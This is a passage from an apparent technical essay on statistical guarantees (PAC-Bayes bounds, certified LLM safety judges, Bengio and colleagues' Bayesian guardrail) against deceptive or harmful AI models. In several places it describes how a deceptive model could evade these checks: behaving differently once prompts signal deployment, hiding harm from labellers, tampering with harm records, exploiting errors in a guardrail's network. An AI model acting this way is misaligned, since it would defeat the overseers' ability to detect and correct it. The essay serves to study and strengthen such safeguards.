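With c = 10, the 0.1% becomes 1%. With c = 1,000, it becomes 98%, which is almost no guarantee. Each additional factor of ten in c requires 3.3 more bits in the prior, so a guarantee of 1% takes 10 bits if c is 10 and about 27 bits if c is a million. A few bits matter here because the arguments about goals involve differences of this size.

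The factor c has to hold for B, which may be rare. We therefore can't simply take it from the experiments of Mingard and colleagues, in which SGD and random sampling agreed to within about a factor of ten on the most common functions. When a fifth of the labels were random, about 76% of training runs ended at functions that random sampling never found. If those functions together had a prior probability of 1%, SGD favoured them by a factor of 76. Nobody knows whether deceptive models would be over- or under-represented in the same way.

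The factor of ten also excludes any bias SGD may have toward either an aligned or a deceptive model when the two behave identically on the test inputs, because such a comparison counts them as one function.

A small KL between SGD and the random sampler wouldn't determine c either. Suppose the sampler produces a deceptive model once in a million draws and SGD once in a hundred, while both produce all other models in the same relative proportions. SGD is then 10,000 times as likely to produce a deceptive model, but the KL between the two distributions is only 0.08 nats. The KL is small because it averages the log ratio of the two probabilities over SGD's runs, and for 99% of those runs the probabilities are almost equal.

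A developer can estimate how often SGD produces a deceptive model without a prior, by training many models and counting the deceptive ones. If 299 independent runs produced none, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that SGD produces one less than 1% of the time. The prior is useful only when the developer has no reliable test for deception or the runs are too expensive, and c is also hardest to measure in those cases.

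### Choosing a loss that counts misbehaviour

The loss in a PAC-Bayes bound can be 1 when a model's response is harmful and 0 otherwise, instead of counting wrong labels. The bound then gives an upper limit on how often the model responds harmfully. The developer doesn't need a prior probability for deceptive goals, because the bound covers harmful responses whatever their cause.

The examples must be drawn independently from the distribution the guarantee is meant to cover. If that is deployment, they must include opportunities for harm at the rate they occur there. If a model fixed in advance gives no harmful response in 50,000 such situations, we can say with 95% confidence that its harm rate is at most 0.006%. A model with that rate could still give 60 harmful responses a day if it answers a million daily requests. If the developer also trains on these situations, and the KL is 5,000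 nats, the upper bound rises to about 10%.

Some mismatch between the sample and deployment is tolerable. If no kind of situation is more than 100 times as common in deployment as in the source of the sample, the harm rate can be at most 100 times higher, or 0.6% for the fixed model. But if deployment includes situations that the source never produces, no finite factor covers them, and a deceptive model that causes harm only in those situations could have a perfect record on the sample.

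The developer also needs to recognise harm. The true harm rate is at most the recorded rate plus the rate of harmful responses that the labellers miss. If labellers overlook harm in 2% of all responses, a guarantee that recorded harm is at most 0.006% only guarantees that true harm is at most about 2%. For ordinary mistakes, experts could estimate the missed rate by checking a random subset of the labels, but a model that deliberately hides harm could fool the experts too.

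### Certificates for safety monitors

A more modest use of PAC-Bayes is to certify a separate model that monitors the first one. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, do this for language models that label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. An ICML 2026 paper, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Safety Monitoring*, presents the same method.

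Lamb and colleagues adapt existing judges from the Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard families to each benchmark's safety rules. They freeze the original weights and train only a short list of numbers in each layer, sometimes just one. Fixed random matrices turn these numbers into changes to all the layer's weight matrices, so the description-length prior has to cover only these numbers.

After training, they round the numbers to 2 or 4 bits each. The decoder also needs a scale factor to restore the numbers to their original size. In a judge with 32 layers and one 2-bit number per layer, the numbers take 64 bits, but giving each layer its own 16-bit scale factor adds 512. Lamb and colleagues' LoRA-GT method uses one scale factor for the whole model, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80. With 792 examples, this lowers the margin in the square-root formula from about 0.5 to about 0.2.

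They tested five judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets. The ranges below cover the five judges, and the bounds hold with 95% confidence.

| Data | Examples | Source of the responses | Upper bound on error | Measured test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | ten open-weight models | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | none (prompts only) | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% |
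| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | Mistral-7B | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | Alpaca-7B | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% |

Every bound for the ordinary low-rank adapters was vacuous. On BeaverTails, describing these adapters took between 0.8 and 28 million bits. The compact adapters' test errors on BeaverTails were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher, but only the compact adapters have a useful guarantee.

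A test set can often give a tighter bound, as it did for image classifiers. On the two smallest datasets, setting aside about 10% of the examples (only about 80 for Egida) was enough to make an ordinary held-out bound tighter than the PAC-Bayes one. Lamb and colleagues respond that safety data are scarce, and that a held-out bound doesn't show how the adapter's complexity affects generalisation.

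For safety, the kind of error matters as much as the total. If 1% of a model's responses are harmful, a judge that labels everything safe has an error of only 1%. A guarantee of at most 17% error therefore doesn't ensure that the judge catches any harmful responses. *Controlling Multiple Errors Simultaneously with a PAC-Bayes Bound*, by Adams, Shawe-Taylor and Guedj, bounds the probabilities of several kinds of error at once, which could separate missed violations from false alarms.

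The certificate also applies only while the monitored model, its system prompt, its text-generation method and the distribution of user prompts stay the same. The Egida certificate, for instance, covers a mixture of ten models and doesn't apply to any one of them alone. Lamb and colleagues say that after a change, the developer can recompute the bound for an existing adapter with one pass over a labelled sample from the new conditions. But if a deceptive model starts behaving differently because its prompts now contain signs of deployment, the developer can collect that sample only after the change.

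The 80 bits also don't describe what the judge learned before adaptation. If the frozen weights make the judge ignore harmful responses that contain a certain phrase, and small adapters rarely remove this flaw, nearly every judge under the prior has it. P(B) is then close to 1, and a short adapter is no evidence that the flaw is absent. The error bound remains valid as long as the benchmarks weren't in the judges' original training data, and Lamb and colleagues report that they know of no such overlap.

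### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the probability of harm from each proposed action instead of the average over a data source. Each theory in a countable set describes how the observations arise and gives a probability that a particular action would cause harm. A system starts with a prior over these theories and updates it by Bayes' rule, and a guardrail rejects actions whose risk might be too high.

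Their first result requires independent observations from one source, and theories that all make different predictions about them. The bound comes from the theory with the largest product of its posterior probability and the probability of harm it assigns to the action. With enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability this theory assigns. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

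The second result allows each observation to depend on earlier ones, as happens when an agent's actions affect what it sees next. The true theory may then never dominate the posterior, but with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior probability never drops below δ times its prior probability. This holds because the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability never increases on average, so the chance that the reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.

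This leads to a simple limit on harm, with the same confidence:

true probability of harm ≤ largest product / (δ × prior probability of the true theory).

If the true theory has a prior probability of 0.001 and δ is 0.05, the limit on the harm probability is the largest product divided by 0.00005. To guarantee a harm probability below 1%, the largest product would have to be below 1 in 2 million. Bengio and colleagues note that the limit can be far above 1.

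They therefore also give a stronger version, which ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true theory at every step. The highest harm probability among the remaining theories is then a valid upper limit on the true probability of harm. In the same example, α could be 0.00004. A theory with a posterior probability of 1 in 10,000 would stay in the set, and if it predicted certain harm, the guardrail would reject the action.

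Both versions require the true theory to be in the set with a positive prior probability. Bengio describes this as assuming a "sufficiently broad prior". PAC-Bayes doesn't require this, but it does need data from the source the guarantee covers. Bengio and colleagues' stronger version doesn't need such data, so it could in principle cover a situation unlike any before. However, someone has to choose α without knowing the true theory's prior probability. If that theory takes 100 bits to describe under a description-length prior, α must be below about 4 × 10⁻³² for 95% confidence, and the set may then include a great many wild theories.

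Bengio and colleagues also discuss two theories that agree on all the data. Under one, the harm signal means that harm has occurred, while under the other it means that the system has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same observations, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value. The same is true of aligned and deceptive models that fit equally well. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories, and it can then reject the first attempt to tamper with the record if tampering is also harmful under the first theory.

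One could treat "this model is aligned" and "this model is deceptive" in the same way. The guardrail wouldn't need their exact odds, only a prior that gives deception enough probability to stay in the set. If these were the only two theories and α were 0.00004, deception would stay in the set at the earlier example's odds of 1 to 1,024 but drop out at 1 to 262,144. The choice of prior still matters, but an error of a few bits changes the result only when the odds are near the threshold.

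A guardrail that considers every plausible danger may allow the agent few actions. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a fixed limit caused an explosion and ended the game. There were 1,024 candidate theories of the rewards, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. Intermediate values gave results similar to those of a guardrail that averaged the harm probability over all theories.

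The game was small enough to compute the posterior exactly, which is impossible for a realistic set of theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior, but they acknowledge that the network would make mistakes and that the agent might learn to exploit them. The guarantee would then depend on how the network behaves on the unusual actions an agent might find. Many networks that fit the same training data could behave differently on those actions, so the guarantee would depend on which one SGD produced.
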